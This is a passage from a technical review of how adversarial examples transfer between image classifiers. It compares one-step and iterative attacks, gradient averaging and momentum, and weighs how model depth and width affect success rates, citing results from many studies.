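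B's ordinary error is about 22%, so the unfiltered figures represent increases of roughly 30, 29 and 10 points. The least-likely-class attack therefore looks much weaker than its 32% error suggests. It differs from FGSM in its aim as well as its number of steps, so its poor transfer can't be attributed to iteration alone.

FGSM's lead over BIM on unfiltered examples was small but consistent, at between 1 and 10 points in all twelve pairings of different networks. The lead was larger when Kurakin's team counted an answer as wrong only if the correct class was missing from the target's top five. By that measure, the error on unfiltered examples transferred from A to B was 28% for FGSM and 17% for BIM, although BIM did far better on the surrogate itself (76% against 46%).

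### A different ranking on other ImageNet networks

Wu and colleagues compared FGSM with IGSM, the same kind of attack as BIM, at a perturbation budget of 15. IGSM took five steps of size 5. They used only images that all the tested networks classified correctly, so their error rates exclude mistakes the networks make on unmodified images. They counted adversarial examples whether or not they fooled the surrogate.

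The six networks came from three families. VGG networks are plain stacks of convolutional layers, while ResNets and DenseNets add connections that skip over layers. IGSM transferred better for 22 of the 30 pairs. The other eight were exactly the pairs with a VGG surrogate and a ResNet or DenseNet target.

| Surrogate | Target | FGSM | IGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | DenseNet-161 | 38.5% | 73.6% |
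| DenseNet-121 | VGG-16 | 41.0% | 57.8% |
| ResNet-18 | ResNet-101 | 36.9% | 43.4% |
| VGG-16 | VGG-13 | 61.9% | 91.1% |
| VGG-16 | DenseNet-121 | 21.1% | 16.8% |
| VGG-16 | ResNet-18 | 35.2% | 26.1% |

Wu and colleagues conclude that the better attack depends on how similar the two models are. Similarity clearly matters, because IGSM's largest leads are between models of the same family, but it can't be the whole explanation. Between DenseNet-121 and VGG-16, the better attack changes depending on which model is the source, even though their similarity is the same in both directions. The iterative attack also had no advantage between Kurakin's networks A and B, which are about as similar as two separately trained networks can be.

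The result also held with more than five steps. In a later experiment with partly different networks, IGSM took 100 steps of size 1 at the same budget and beat FGSM for 14 of 20 pairs. Five of the six exceptions again had a VGG surrogate and a target from another family. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 10, IGSM scored 85.9% and FGSM 71.6% when transferring from a ResNet-20 to a DenseNet.

### The number and size of the steps

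Su, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?*, tested transfer from each of 18 ImageNet networks to every other, giving 306 surrogate–target pairs. They found that FGSM transferred at least as well as I-FGSM when any misclassification counted as success, and that I-FGSM transferred better with fewer iterations.

Their choice of step size probably contributed to this result. They divided the budget by the number of iterations, so a pixel reaches the edge of the budget only if its gradient keeps the same sign throughout. If the sign is opposite in one of ten steps, the pixel ends at 0.8ε, and if it is opposite in four, at 0.2ε. FGSM moves every pixel by the full ε. More iterations can therefore produce a smaller perturbation, so the comparison mixes the effects of extra optimization and a smaller change. In Wu's comparison, which used five steps of 5 with a budget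 of 15, a pixel can take one step in the opposite direction and still reach the edge.

Su's team also used large budgets, showing I-FGSM results for 0.1 to 0.3 on a 0 to 1 scale. That is about 26 to 77 on the 0 to 255 scale, on which Kurakin's team used 16. The ranking from Su's team applies only to untargeted attacks, which succeed if the network gives any wrong answer. When the team used FGSM to force a particular wrong class, it succeeded on less than 3% of images even on the surrogate, whereas I-FGSM with ten iterations worked well on every network.

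*Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (2017) attacked an Inception v3 at a budget of 16 and also found that success on the other networks gradually fell as the number of I-FGSM iterations increased from 1 to 10. *Bag of Tricks to Boost Adversarial Transferability* (2024) reports that the best number of iterations and the best step size vary from attack to attack, and that many papers use ten iterations simply because an influential earlier one did.

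Adding steps can improve or worsen transfer, depending on the step size. Wu's team used several surrogates at once to force a chosen wrong class, with a perturbation budget of 20. More iterations made transfer worse at a step size of 5 but better at larger step sizes. The best step size was about 15, at which two steps in the same direction would exceed the budget. Wu and colleagues suggest that large steps keep the attack from settling into a solution that works only on the surrogates.

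### Overfitting to the surrogate

Kurakin's team proposed that iterative attacks overfit to the surrogate's particular parameters, but did not test the idea. A model that overfits in training keeps fitting its training data more closely but eventually does worse on new data. Similarly, an iterative attack would keep getting better at fooling the surrogate but eventually get worse at fooling the target.

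The two-pixel example from the comparison of FGSM and PGD shows how this can happen. The surrogate's loss rose by (10u + 3v − uv)/100, where u and v were the changes to the two pixels. With each change limited to 8 in either direction, FGSM ended at (+8, +8) and PGD at (+8, −8). Suppose a target has the same gradient at the clean image but possibly a different uv term.

| Rise in the target's loss | After FGSM | After PGD |
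|---|---|---|
| (10u + 3v − uv)/100, as in the surrogate | 0.40 | 1.20 |
| (10u + 3v)/100, with no curvature | 1.04 | 0.56 |
| (10u + 3v + uv)/100, with opposite curvature | 1.68 | −0.08 |

PGD follows the surrogate's curvature, so it transfers better than FGSM only if the target shares enough of that curvature. If the target's term is −cuv, the two attacks are equally effective at c = 0.375. PGD transfers better above that value and FGSM below it. Gradient alignment at the clean image is perfect in all three rows, so it can't predict which attack will transfer better.

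How much the two attacks differ also depends on the budget. In this example, the second pixel's gradient changes sign only when the first pixel has increased by more than 3, so with a budget below 3 the two attacks produce the same image. *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?* (2025) found that in image transformers undergoing adversarial training, FGSM and seven-step PGD produced similar perturbations at small budgets. As the budget grew, the perturbations diverged and FGSM became weaker relative to PGD. These were white-box attacks, so the results don't show whether the divergence helps or hurts transfer.

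Shared curvature could also explain why it matters which network is the surrogate in Wu's results. Transfer depends on the fraction of the surrogate's curvature that the target shares, which can change when the two networks swap roles. If a DenseNet shared most of its curvature with a VGG network, but the VGG had much curvature of its own, IGSM would transfer well from the DenseNet to the VGG but badly in the other direction. Wu's team did not measure curvature this way, so this is only a possible explanation.

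Measuring transfer throughout a single attack is a better test of overfitting. Wang, Ren and colleagues (2020), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting and Boosting Adversarial Transferability*, ran attacks for 100 steps of 2/255 at a budget of 16/255. One of these, an iterative attack with momentum, transferred best at an intermediate step. The step size was fixed, so smaller steps can't explain the later decline, whereas they could in Su's experiment.

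To show that extra steps harm transfer, researchers need to show that the target's error falls as the attack continues. A large gap between the attack's success on the surrogate and on the target is sometimes taken as evidence of overfitting, but it doesn't show harm by itself. If an attack gains 30 points on the surrogate and 10 on the target, the gap widens even though the attack transfers better.

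### Noisy gradients and averaging

Wu and colleagues blame fine irregularities in the surrogate's loss. In their account, two accurate networks have similar losses on a large scale, but each also has small local fluctuations of its own, which make the gradient at any one point noisy. To reduce the noise, they replaced the gradient with an average over m randomly shifted copies of the image:

G(x) = (1/m) Σ ∇ₓL(x + ξᵢ, y)

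Each ξᵢ adds independent Gaussian noise to every pixel, with a standard deviation of 15 in most of their tests. In the earlier example, the random part of the gradient is three times as long as the shared part. Averaging 20 independent copies divides the length of the random part by √20, or about 4.5, which raises the gradient's cosine with the shared direction from 0.32 to 0.83.

Wu's team confirmed on 5,000 images that averaging brought the surrogate's gradient closer to the target's, and that averaging over more samples brought it closer still. They also split one ResNet-34 gradient, for a photograph of a table lamp, into its averaged direction and the remainder. A small change along either direction fooled the ResNet. A DenseNet-121 was easy to fool along the averaged direction, but even a large change along the remainder left its prediction the same.

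The averaged attacks transferred much better. For transfer from ResNet-152 to DenseNet-121, IGSM's success rose from 52.5% to 81.3%. To keep the number of gradients equal, the ordinary attack took 100 steps of size 1 and the averaged attack took five steps of size 5 with 20 samples each, so the gain may not come from averaging alone. FGSM gives a cleaner test of averaging because it takes one full-budget step with or without it. Averaging raised FGSM's success from 39.2% to 67.2% for the same pair, and by between 16 and 32 points for each of the 20 pairs tested.

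The FGSM result is strong evidence that noisy gradients limit transfer. But it also shows that noise harms one-step attacks, so noise doesn't automatically favour FGSM over IGSM. If noise were the only reason for IGSM's poor transfer from VGG networks, averaging should give IGSM the lead there too. It mostly does not:

| Surrogate and target | FGSM | IGSM | Averaged FGSM | Averaged IGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
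| ResNet-152 to DenseNet-121 | 39.2% | 52.5% | 67.2% | 81.3% |
| DenseNet-121 to VGG-13 | 53.0% | 62.2% | 72.5% | 82.2% |
| VGG-13 to DenseNet-121 | 23.0% | 24.1% | 48.4% | 49.2% |
| VGG-19 to DenseNet-121 | 28.1% | 27.1% | 58.8% | 57.5% |
| VGG-19 to ResNet-152 | 18.7% | 16.7% | 46.4% | 41.6% |

For VGG surrogates, averaging the gradient over random shifts roughly doubles the success rates of both attacks, which remain close. This suggests that IGSM also follows broader curvature that the target models don't share. Averaging would not remove such curvature. In the two-pixel example, the gradient changes in proportion to u and v, so the effects of opposite random shifts cancel and the averaged gradient equals the original.

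The benefit of averaging depends on the amount of noise. Too little fails to smooth the loss, and too much gives a gradient that no longer describes the area around the image. The best standard deviation was about 15 for ResNet-18 and 20 for DenseNet-161. On CIFAR-10, averaging made no real difference when the surrogate was LeNet, an older network with only 76.9% accuracy, but it raised FGSM's success from 71.6% to 90.0% with a ResNet-20 surrogate and a DenseNet target.

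Jiang and Chen's experiments further support the noise account. Randomly resizing and padding the image at each step also combines gradients from different versions of it, so it should help most when the surrogate's gradient is noisy. With an ordinary ResNet-50 as the surrogate, it raised average success against four ImageNet targets from 44.0% to 58.6%. With an adversarially trained surrogate, it lowered success from 76.0% to 65.7%. Resizing displaced the gradient by similar amounts for both kinds of surrogate but reduced its variance only for ordinary ones, whose gradients were noisy without it. Jiang and Chen offer this only as a possible explanation, and the pattern did not hold on CIFAR-100.

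### Momentum

Momentum combines gradients from successive steps of an attack instead of from nearby points. Before each step, the attacker divides the new gradient by the sum of its absolute entries and adds it to a running total:

gₜ₊₁ = μgₜ + ∇ₓL(xₜ, y)/‖∇ₓL(xₜ, y)‖₁

The next step follows the sign of the total. With μ = 1, earlier gradients count as much as the latest one. If a pixel's scaled gradients over three steps are 0.3, −0.1 and 0.2, the running totals are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.4. All three are positive, so the attack brightens the pixel at every step, whereas I-FGSM would darken it at the second.

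*Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* reports that as the number of iterations increased from 1 to 10, I-FGSM's success rate on other networks fell, while the momentum attack's stayed high. The paper attributes the difference to less overfitting by the momentum attack. Iteration therefore need not reduce transfer if the attack does not follow every change in the surrogate's gradient.

Wu's team compared momentum with gradient averaging, using five steps of size 5 for both. Attacks transferred from ResNet-18 to DenseNet-121 succeeded 65.6% of the time with momentum, 73.1% with gradient averaging, and 86.5% with both. Gradient averaging did better than momentum on all six model pairs tested, but it used 20 gradients per step instead of one. The gain from combining them suggests that they don't remove exactly the same errors.

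### Interactions between perturbed pixels

Wang's team looked at how the parts of a perturbation work together. Two changed pixels interact positively if changing both helps the attack more than the sum of their separate effects, which *Proving Common Mechanisms Shared by Twelve Methods of Boosting Adversarial Transferability* (2022) summarizes as "1+1>2". If v(S) measures the attack's strength when only the pixels in S keep their changes, the interaction in a two-pixel image is

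I = v(both) − v(first) − v(second) + v(neither)

In the earlier example, with v as the rise in loss, changing the first pixel by +8 raises the loss by 0.80 on its own. FGSM's change to the second pixel raises it by 0.24 on its own, but the two changes together raise it by only 0.40, so their interaction is −0.64. PGD's change to the second pixel lowers the loss by 0.24 on its own, but together with the first change it raises the loss by 1.20, so the interaction is +0.64. PGD's second change therefore helps the attack only in combination with the first, and in a target model without the uv term, combining them would add nothing beyond their separate effects.

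For larger images, Wang and colleagues average the interaction between two pixels over every possible set of other changed pixels. They do this with the Shapley value, a game-theory method of dividing a group's total reward among its members. The reward, v, is the network's highest score for a wrong class minus its score for the correct one when a given set of pixels is changed. Calculating every interaction would be impractical, but the average over all pairs of n pixels is simpler to compute. For each pixel i, the attacker computes v(all) − v(all except i) − v(i alone) + v(none), then averages the results and divides by n − 1.

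They argue that an attack with many steps produces larger average interactions than one large step. Let g be the gradient at the clean image and H the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, which describes its curvature. After m small steps of size α, the perturbation is approximately

δ ≈ αmg + ½α²m(m − 1)Hg

A single large step produces only the first term. Iterative attacks add the second because they recompute the gradient after each step. To second order, the interaction between pixels a and b is δ_a H_ab δ_b, and the second term raises the average interaction by an amount proportional to ‖Hg‖², which can't be negative.

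The proof covers attacks that add raw gradients rather than their signs, and it ignores clipping. It also drops higher-order terms and compares perturbations whose lengths are only roughly equal. It therefore doesn't establish the result for FGSM and PGD as researchers use them, and it doesn't show that larger interactions reduce transfer.

Wang's team used experiments to link interactions to transfer. They attacked ResNets and DenseNets with many versions of an iterative attack, stopped each perturbation at the same Euclidean length, and found that versions with larger average interactions transferred less well. They then added a penalty on interactions to PGD, treating the image as a 16 by 16 grid of blocks to save computation. Under a per-pixel budget, the penalty improved transfer for all 39 pairs with a single surrogate. For example, the success rate of attacks transferred from DenseNet-201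 to Inception v4 rose from 37.6% to 63.0%.

These success rates are somewhat optimistic. For each image, Wang's team chose the step at which the other images transferred best to the target, which requires access to the target's outputs. They did the same for ordinary PGD, so the comparison is still reasonable. It is less clear that the penalty works by preventing overfitting. Perturbations made using only the penalty, with no term for causing misclassification, also transferred moderately well. The penalty may therefore disrupt patterns that many networks use, as well as make the attack less specific to its surrogate.

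Wang and colleagues also argue that gradient averaging and a modified form of momentum reduce interactions. In their calculation, momentum halves the second term of the perturbation. The interaction account is closely related to the other two, since all three describe attacks that follow details of the surrogate's loss that the target may not share. The success of gradient averaging is consistent with both the noise and the interaction accounts, so it isn't evidence for one over the other.

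### Transfer to other kinds of classifier

Hsain and colleagues recently tested transfer from a VGG-16 surrogate to very different classifiers, which use only hand-designed summaries of edge directions. FGSM reduced accuracy more than PGD in all 32 combinations of four classifiers and eight settings, and also for a shallow neural network trained on the same summaries. On VGG-16 itself, PGD reduced accuracy more, to about 1%, compared with about 18% for FGSM.

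The size of the effect is hard to judge because Hsain's team attacked the same images they had trained the classifiers on. One support vector machine with a curved boundary correctly classified 74.3% of these images before the attacks, but only 33.4% of unseen images in cross-validation. Its accuracy on the training images fell to 31.0% under FGSM and 43.2% under PGD, but much of that drop could reflect the loss of memorized answers. The linear support vector machine gives a fairer test because its accuracy was almost the same on training images (42.0%) and unseen ones (41.3%). FGSM still lowered accuracy more than PGD did, to 27.4% compared with 32.5%.

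Hsain and colleagues suggest that PGD changes high-level features of the surrogate that the edge summaries discard, while FGSM disrupts the edges themselves. But FGSM also did better against AlexNet, an ordinary convolutional network, reducing its accuracy from 90% to about 77%, compared with 83% for PGD, so the edge summaries can't be the only reason FGSM transferred better. The surrogate was a VGG network and the targets were not, a setting in which Wu's team usually found FGSM ahead.

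Alevcan, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Efficiency-Efficacy Dilemma*, attacked a random forest that detects malware from 30 measurements of a program file. They trained a small neural network on the forest's answers and used it as the surrogate. FGSM caused more errors than ten-step PGD at all eight perturbation budgets. At a budget of 0.15 standard deviations of each feature, the forest's error rate was 52.9% under FGSM and 43.7% under PGD. Both figures include its ordinary error rate of about 12%. The attacks changed the measurements without producing working program files, so the results don't show that real malware would evade the detector.

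PGD's perturbations were on average 21% shorter in Euclidean length than FGSM's, which explains only part of FGSM's lead. At a budget of 0.03, PGD's perturbations were about as long as FGSM's would be at 0.024. Estimating FGSM's result at 0.024 by interpolating between its results at 0.02 and 0.03 reduces its lead from four points to about one. At a budget of 0.20, however, PGD's perturbations were about as long as FGSM's at 0.15, and FGSM still led by nearly eight points.

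Alevcan and colleagues attribute the remaining difference to PGD overfitting the surrogate, but their figures don't support this well. Their transferability score is each attack's success rate on the forest divided by its success rate on the surrogate. The published scores imply a surrogate success rate of about 66% for both attacks at every budget. That conflicts with their statement that success on the surrogate rose with the budget, and it provides no evidence that PGD fitted the surrogate more closely. Their significance test also treats the eight budgets as separate observations, although all of them involve the same two models.

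A comparison of FGSM and PGD can be impossible to interpret if their budgets differ. *Brain Tumor Classifiers Under Attack* (2026) reports transfer between classifiers of brain scans at budgets of 0.04 and 0.05 for FGSM but 0.03 for PGD. PGD took ten steps of 0.003, so it could use its full budget only on pixels whose gradient never changed sign, while FGSM could change every pixel by more than PGD's maximum. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026), which also studies medical images, tests its attacks, including FGSM, I-FGSM and PGD, at the same five budgets from 2/255 to 32/255.

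## Experiments that vary the size of the model

Adversarial examples often transfer better from a large network to a small one than from a small network to a large one, but the main reason seems to be that the small network is easier to fool. When researchers keep the target the same, the smaller surrogate often works better. Clear exceptions include VGG networks on ImageNet and a greatly widened ResNet on CIFAR-10, so size alone does not determine how good a surrogate is.

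### Comparing surrogates against the same target

The six ImageNet networks that Wu and colleagues compared include a small and a large ResNet, with 18 and 101 layers. IGSM succeeded 57.2% of the time from ResNet-101 to ResNet-18 but only 43.4% of the time from ResNet-18 to ResNet-101, which makes the large network look like the better surrogate. The other four networks provide a check, because the study includes attacks on each of them from both ResNets and attacks from each of them on both ResNets. These are the IGSM success rates:

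| Other network | From ResNet-18 | From ResNet-101 | Against ResNet-18 | Against ResNet-101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-13 | 58.0% | 41.6% | 26.8% | 10.8% |
| VGG-16 | 51.7% | 40.0% | 26.1% | 11.1% |
| DenseNet-121 | 49.2% | 46.9% | 63.8% | 50.7% |
| DenseNet-161 | 35.8% | 43.2% | 56.3% | 54.6% |

ResNet-18 is a better surrogate than ResNet-101 against three of the four target networks, by 16 points against VGG-13 but only 2 against DenseNet-121. With FGSM, it is better against all four. ResNet-18 is also an easier target than ResNet-101 for every surrogate, including with FGSM. Attacks from ResNet-101 to ResNet-18 therefore seem to succeed more often than the reverse because ResNet-18 is an easier target, even though ResNet-101 is usually the weaker surrogate.

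Averaged over the four outside networks, ResNet-18 was about 11.5 points easier to fool than ResNet-101 and 5.8 points better as a surrogate. If these effects were additive, attacks from ResNet-101 to ResNet-18 would succeed 5.7 points more often than attacks in the reverse direction, but the actual difference was 13.8 points. Success rates rarely add exactly, but the discrepancy is a reason to treat these rough estimates with caution. None of the outside networks is a ResNet, and ResNet-101 may be a better surrogate against its own family than against others.

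The choice of images may also make small targets look weaker. Wu and colleagues used only images that every network classified correctly. A small network probably classifies some of these by a narrower margin than a larger, more accurate one, so a perturbation can fool the small network more easily even if both networks' losses rise by the same amount.

The two DenseNets follow a similar pattern. IGSM examples made on DenseNet-161 fooled DenseNet-121 78.5% of the time, and those made on DenseNet-121 fooled DenseNet-161 73.6% of the time. The smaller DenseNet-121 was the better surrogate against ResNet-18 (63.8% against 56.3%) and, by two or three percentage points, against both VGG networks. DenseNet-161 was better against ResNet-101 (54.6% against 50.7%). DenseNet-161 was also harder to fool than DenseNet-121 from every surrogate outside the DenseNet family, with both attacks.

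Two pairs of networks can't prove much. With 5,000 images, chance in the choice of images could alone produce a difference of about two percentage points between success rates near 50%. Each network is also a single trained copy, so another training run might change which of two surrogates ranks higher. The networks in each pair differ in more than depth. ResNet-101 uses a different kind of block from ResNet-18 and has a final representation four times as wide, and DenseNet-161 has wider layers than DenseNet-121.

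### Noise in the gradients of deeper networks

Wu and colleagues could not fully explain why deeper surrogates transferred less well. Noisy gradients are an obvious possible explanation. If depth adds noise, averaging the gradient over randomly shifted copies of the image should help deep surrogates more than shallow ones. The study does not make this comparison, but its results for two further pairs allow it. The table compares ordinary IGSM with the version that averages gradients.

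| Surrogates | Target | Shallower, ordinary | Deeper, ordinary | Shallower, averaged | Deeper, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 and ResNet-152 | DenseNet-121 | 51.5% | 52.5% | 76.4% | 81.3% |
| ResNet-34 and ResNet-152 | VGG-13 | 53.8% | 47.7% | 74.8% | 71.1% |
| ResNet-34 and ResNet-152 | VGG-19 | 49.1% | 42.9% | 74.5% | 72.6% |
| VGG-13 and VGG-19 | DenseNet-121 | 24.1% | 27.1% | 49.2% | 57.5% |
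| VGG-13 and VGG-19 | ResNet-34 | 25.1% | 27.6% | 54.1% | 60.7% |
| VGG-13 and VGG-19 | ResNet-152 | 14.3% | 16.7% | 33.5% | 41.6% |

Averaging helped the deeper surrogate more in all six rows. Against the VGG targets, it reduced ResNet-34's lead over ResNet-152 from about six points to four in one case and two in the other. Higher success rates leave less room for differences, and that may explain part of the reduction, but it can't explain why ResNet-152's lead against DenseNet-121 grew from one point to five. The two attacks also took different numbers of steps, so averaging was not the only change.

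The VGG results also contradict the study's general advice to avoid deep surrogates. VGG-19 was a better surrogate than VGG-13 against all three targets even without averaging, and averaging widened its lead from two or three points to seven or eight. In both pairs, the extra layers may make the gradient noisier but also bring its underlying direction closer to that of other networks. The better surrogate would then depend on how much of the noise the attack removes.

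The deeper network is not always the better surrogate for other attacks that combine many gradients, though. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability through Block Stretch and Shrink* (2025) tests an attack that combines gradients from 21 altered versions of the image. ResNet-18 was a better surrogate than ResNet-101 against at least seven targets, including the transformers Visformer and Swin. The paper suggests that surrogates differ in how well their early layers preserve the differences between the altered versions. ResNet-18 was also the strongest of the surrogates tested in *Query-Free Adversarial Transfer via Undertrained Surrogates* (2020).

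### Depth on small images

Digit classifiers give a cleaner test of depth, because Wu and colleagues kept every hidden layer at 500 units and changed only the number of layers. A network with no hidden layers is a linear classifier. They used FGSM with a budget of 40 out of 255, with these success rates:

| Hidden layers in surrogate | Target with 0 | Target with 2 | Target with 4 | Target with 8 |
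|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 62.9% | 62.9% | 64.4% |
| 2 | 52.9% | – | 48.3% | 49.4% |
| 4 | 47.3% | 43.1% | – | 44.8% |
| 8 | 31.2% | 29.2% | 29.0% | – |

In this experiment, attacks transferred less well from large models to small ones than in the opposite direction. Attacks from the deepest network to the linear one succeeded 31.2% of the time, compared with 64.4% from the linear network to the deepest. Almost all of the difference comes from the surrogate. Changing only the surrogate moves the success rate by 20 to 34 points, while changing only the target moves it by less than 5. FGSM takes only one step, so the deep surrogates' poor results can't come from an iterative attack overfitting to them. Their gradients at the clean image must already point in a direction that is less useful for transfer.

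The paper reports a test accuracy above 98% for all four of these networks, which is puzzling because a linear classifier of MNIST digits usually reaches only about 92%. The linear network was therefore probably the least accurate of the four as well as the best surrogate.

On CIFAR-10, the same team compared ResNets with 20, 44 and 56 layers, using FGSM with a budget of 10. Attacks transferred better from the larger network in two of the three pairs (for example, 66.2% from ResNet-56 to ResNet-20 and 64.0% in the other direction). Between ResNet-20 and ResNet-44, attacks from the smaller network did better, at 70.4% compared with 65.4%.

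The pattern is clearer when the target is fixed. The shallower surrogate did better in five of six comparisons, and the exception was a difference of less than a point. Against a DenseNet, examples from ResNet-20 and ResNet-44 succeeded 71.6% and 65.8% of the time, but examples from ResNet-56 succeeded only 40.3% of the time, which is suspiciously low. ResNet-44 and ResNet-56 differ by just 12 layers and 0.1 points of accuracy, so the drop may be due more to one training run than to depth.

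A small network can also be both a poor surrogate and a hard target. FGSM examples made on LeNet, an old CIFAR-10 network, fooled ResNet-20 only 29.0% of the time, and attacks from ResNet-20 fooled LeNet only 25.4% of the time. LeNet misclassifies 23.1% of ordinary test images, so if the success rate includes these mistakes, the attack caused few additional errors.

In *Exploring Adversarial Transferability between Kolmogorov-arnold Networks*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2025) varied the depth of a surrogate used against Kolmogorov–Arnold networks, a newer kind of network that replaces the fixed weight on each connection with a learned curve. Ordinary attacks transferred poorly between networks that used different families of curves, which they attribute to steep and irregular losses. Their attack therefore adds the gradient of a second surrogate, a conventional multilayer network trained to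 produce examples that fool robust versions of the first surrogate.

They varied the depth of this second surrogate from one to five and averaged the success rate over eight target networks. Transfer generally fell as depth increased, but the shallowest version also transferred poorly, which they attribute to its limited ability to fit the task. In the digit experiment, by contrast, the linear surrogate was the best. The two experiments are not directly comparable, because the depth of the Kolmogorov–Arnold networks never changed and the second surrogate's task was more complicated than recognizing digits.

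### How size affects the target

Kurakin and colleagues tested how width affects the robustness of Inception v3. They multiplied the number of filters in every layer by a factor between 0.5 and 2, and for each width trained one network normally and another on adversarial examples. Clean accuracy rose with width, so they measured robustness as the ratio of accuracy on adversarial images to accuracy on clean ones.

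Without adversarial training, networks of an intermediate width were the most robust. With adversarial training, robustness to one-step attacks rose steadily with width, and the ratio approached 1 at twice the normal width. For iterative attacks, the ratio also tended to rise with width but did not get close to 1. These were white-box attacks, so they measure how sensitive each network is rather than how easily another network's adversarial examples fool it.

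The same team had earlier tested depth by adding two blocks to Inception v3. With normal training, the original network had a ratio of 0.38 and the deeper version had 0.40 under a one-step attack aimed at the least likely class, with a budget of 16. After adversarial training, both had a ratio of about 0.95.

The team's transfer results show that comparing attacks in both directions between two networks can hide the effects of size. Inception v4 is larger than the study's three versions of Inception v3. With FGSM, judged by unfiltered error, v4 was the hardest target for every surrogate and the worst surrogate against every target. Yet attacks between v4 and any one v3 network produced nearly the same error in both directions, such as 45% and 47%. The three v3 networks also resemble one another more than they resemble v4, so similarity might explain these results without any effect of size.

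Newer networks show a similar benefit from size after adversarial training. In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) adversarially trained 36 ImageNet architectures at a budget of 2/255 and attacked them with 20 steps of PGD. The table gives results at the same budget for the smallest and largest members of two convolutional families and for two transformers.

| Network | Parameters | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Ratio |
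|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 8.1 million | 63.5% | 33.3% | 0.52 |
| DenseNet-201 | 20.2 million | 64.9% | 35.3% | 0.54 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 5.3 million | 64.7% | 34.8% | 0.54 |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 66.7 million | 68.6% | 40.8% | 0.60 |
| ViT-Tiny/16 | 5.7 million | 59.9% | 26.0% | 0.43 |
| ViT-Base/16 | 86.6 million | 68.3% | 36.4% | 0.53 |

Parameter count is not a reliable guide, though. ViT-Base/32 has 88.2 million parameters but a ratio of only 0.46, while ViT-Small/16 reaches 0.53 with a quarter as many. The number after the slash is the width in pixels of each image patch, so the larger network divides the image more coarsely. Awad and colleagues tested transfer only from small surrogates to larger targets. They found strong transfer within families, including from ViT-Tiny to ViT-Base, but their experiments can't show whether a larger surrogate would have done better.

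Mądry and colleagues compared a ResNet on CIFAR-10 with a version whose layers were ten times as wide. With ordinary training, the wide network was more accurate under white-box FGSM (32.7% compared with 27.5%), though seven-step PGD reduced both to below 5%. With adversarial training, the wide network had 50.0% accuracy under PGD and the narrow one 47.1%. But the wide network's clean accuracy was also much higher (87.3% compared with 79.4%), so it was slightly less robust by Kurakin's ratio of adversarial to clean accuracy (0.57 compared with 0.59).

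Capacity matters most for whether adversarial training works at all. On MNIST, Mądry's team started with a network that had 2 and 4 filters in its convolutional layers and 64 units in its hidden layer, then repeatedly doubled its size. The smallest networks could learn to classify ordinary digits, but when trained against PGD they predicted the same class for every image.

*Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically* (2019) questions whether widening a network makes it more robust in general. In its experiments, wider networks resisted sign-based attacks better but remained vulnerable to the Carlini–Wagner attack, which uses an optimizer to search for a perturbation. The paper still supports the view that greater capacity reduces transfer, because the attacks that wider networks resist are the ones that transfer more easily.

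### A wide surrogate that transferred better

Mądry and colleagues also measured transfer between the narrow and wide ResNets. They concluded that greater capacity reduces transfer, but their figures show a more complicated pattern. The table gives the target's accuracy after a seven-step PGD attack with a budget of 8, so lower accuracy means better transfer. In each row, the surrogates had the same kind of training as the target.

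| Training | Target | Clean accuracy | After attack from narrow network | After attack from wide network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Narrow | 92.7% | 6.6% | 1.4% |
| Ordinary | Wide | 95.2% | 10.9% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial (PGD) | Narrow | 79.4% | 57.7% | 65.2% |
| Adversarial (PGD) | Wide | 87.3% | 72.1% | 64.2% |

With ordinary training, the wide network was the better surrogate against both targets. This was true for both PGD and FGSM, though the accuracies under PGD were too close to zero to compare well. FGSM examples made on the narrow network reduced the narrow target's accuracy to 32.9% and the wide target's to 34.9%. Examples made on the wide network reduced them to 27.6% and 21.3%. This is the clearest result in favour of large surrogates, because the target is fixed in each comparison and the networks have the same depth. It comes from a single pair of networks, but it raises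 the possibility that width helps a surrogate even though depth often harms it.

When both networks were adversarially trained, the surrogate of the same size as the target produced stronger attacks. These results are part of the evidence that greater capacity helps a network resist transferred attacks, because a wide target attacked from another wide network kept 64.2% accuracy, compared with 57.7% for a narrow target attacked from another narrow one. But the wide network started with higher accuracy. It lost 23.1 percentage points and the narrow one lost 21.7, so attacks between the wide networks were at least as damaging as those between the narrow ones.

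In an MNIST experiment, Mądry's team trained two copies of a large network and two of a network with twice as many filters, then transferred attacks within each pair. The larger pair kept slightly more accuracy under the transferred attacks. The experiment changed the size of the surrogate and the target together, so the improvement could come from a more robust target, a worse surrogate or weaker alignment between the two.

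### Transformers and commercial services

Transformers provide another test of whether large targets are harder to fool. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Transferability* (Yu, Gu and colleagues, 2023) used two fixed surrogates to attack transformers of several sizes, with 40 steps of PGD and perturbations of up to 16/255. ViT is the standard vision transformer, and DeiT is a version that needs less training data. The figures are prefiltered transfer rates.

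| Target | From ResNet-50 | From ViT-Base |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-Small | 3.8% | 57.6% |
| ViT-Large | 1.0% | 36.4% |
| DeiT-Tiny | 8.2% | 25.6% |
| DeiT-Small | 3.2% | 27.6% |
| DeiT-Base | 2.4% | 29.5% |

Adversarial examples made with ResNet-50 fooled larger transformers less often than smaller ones in both families, and the order was the same for all nine attack methods that the study used with this surrogate. Some of the difference may come from errors that the smaller models would make without any attack. The researchers chose images that all their surrogates classified correctly, but a small target such as DeiT-Tiny could still have misclassified some of them, and a few such errors matter when the transfer rate is only 8%.

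When the adversarial examples were made on ViT-Base, the order of the DeiT networks reversed, and the largest became the easiest to fool. This is probably because DeiT-Base has the same architecture as ViT-Base, while the smaller versions have narrower layers. Its similarity to the surrogate evidently outweighed whatever robustness it had. Mistakes on unperturbed images can't explain the reversal, because they would make the smallest network look weakest.

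Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, built adversarial images on ResNets with 18, 34 and 50 layers and sent them to commercial image-recognition services run by Google, Amazon, Baidu and Alibaba, whose models' sizes are unknown. They used regression to separate the effect of depth from those of the service, the attack and the surrogate's training. In object recognition, depth made almost no difference. The misclassification rates for images built on ResNet-34 and ResNet-50 were each 0.2 points higher than for images built on ResNet-18, with a standard error of 0.3.

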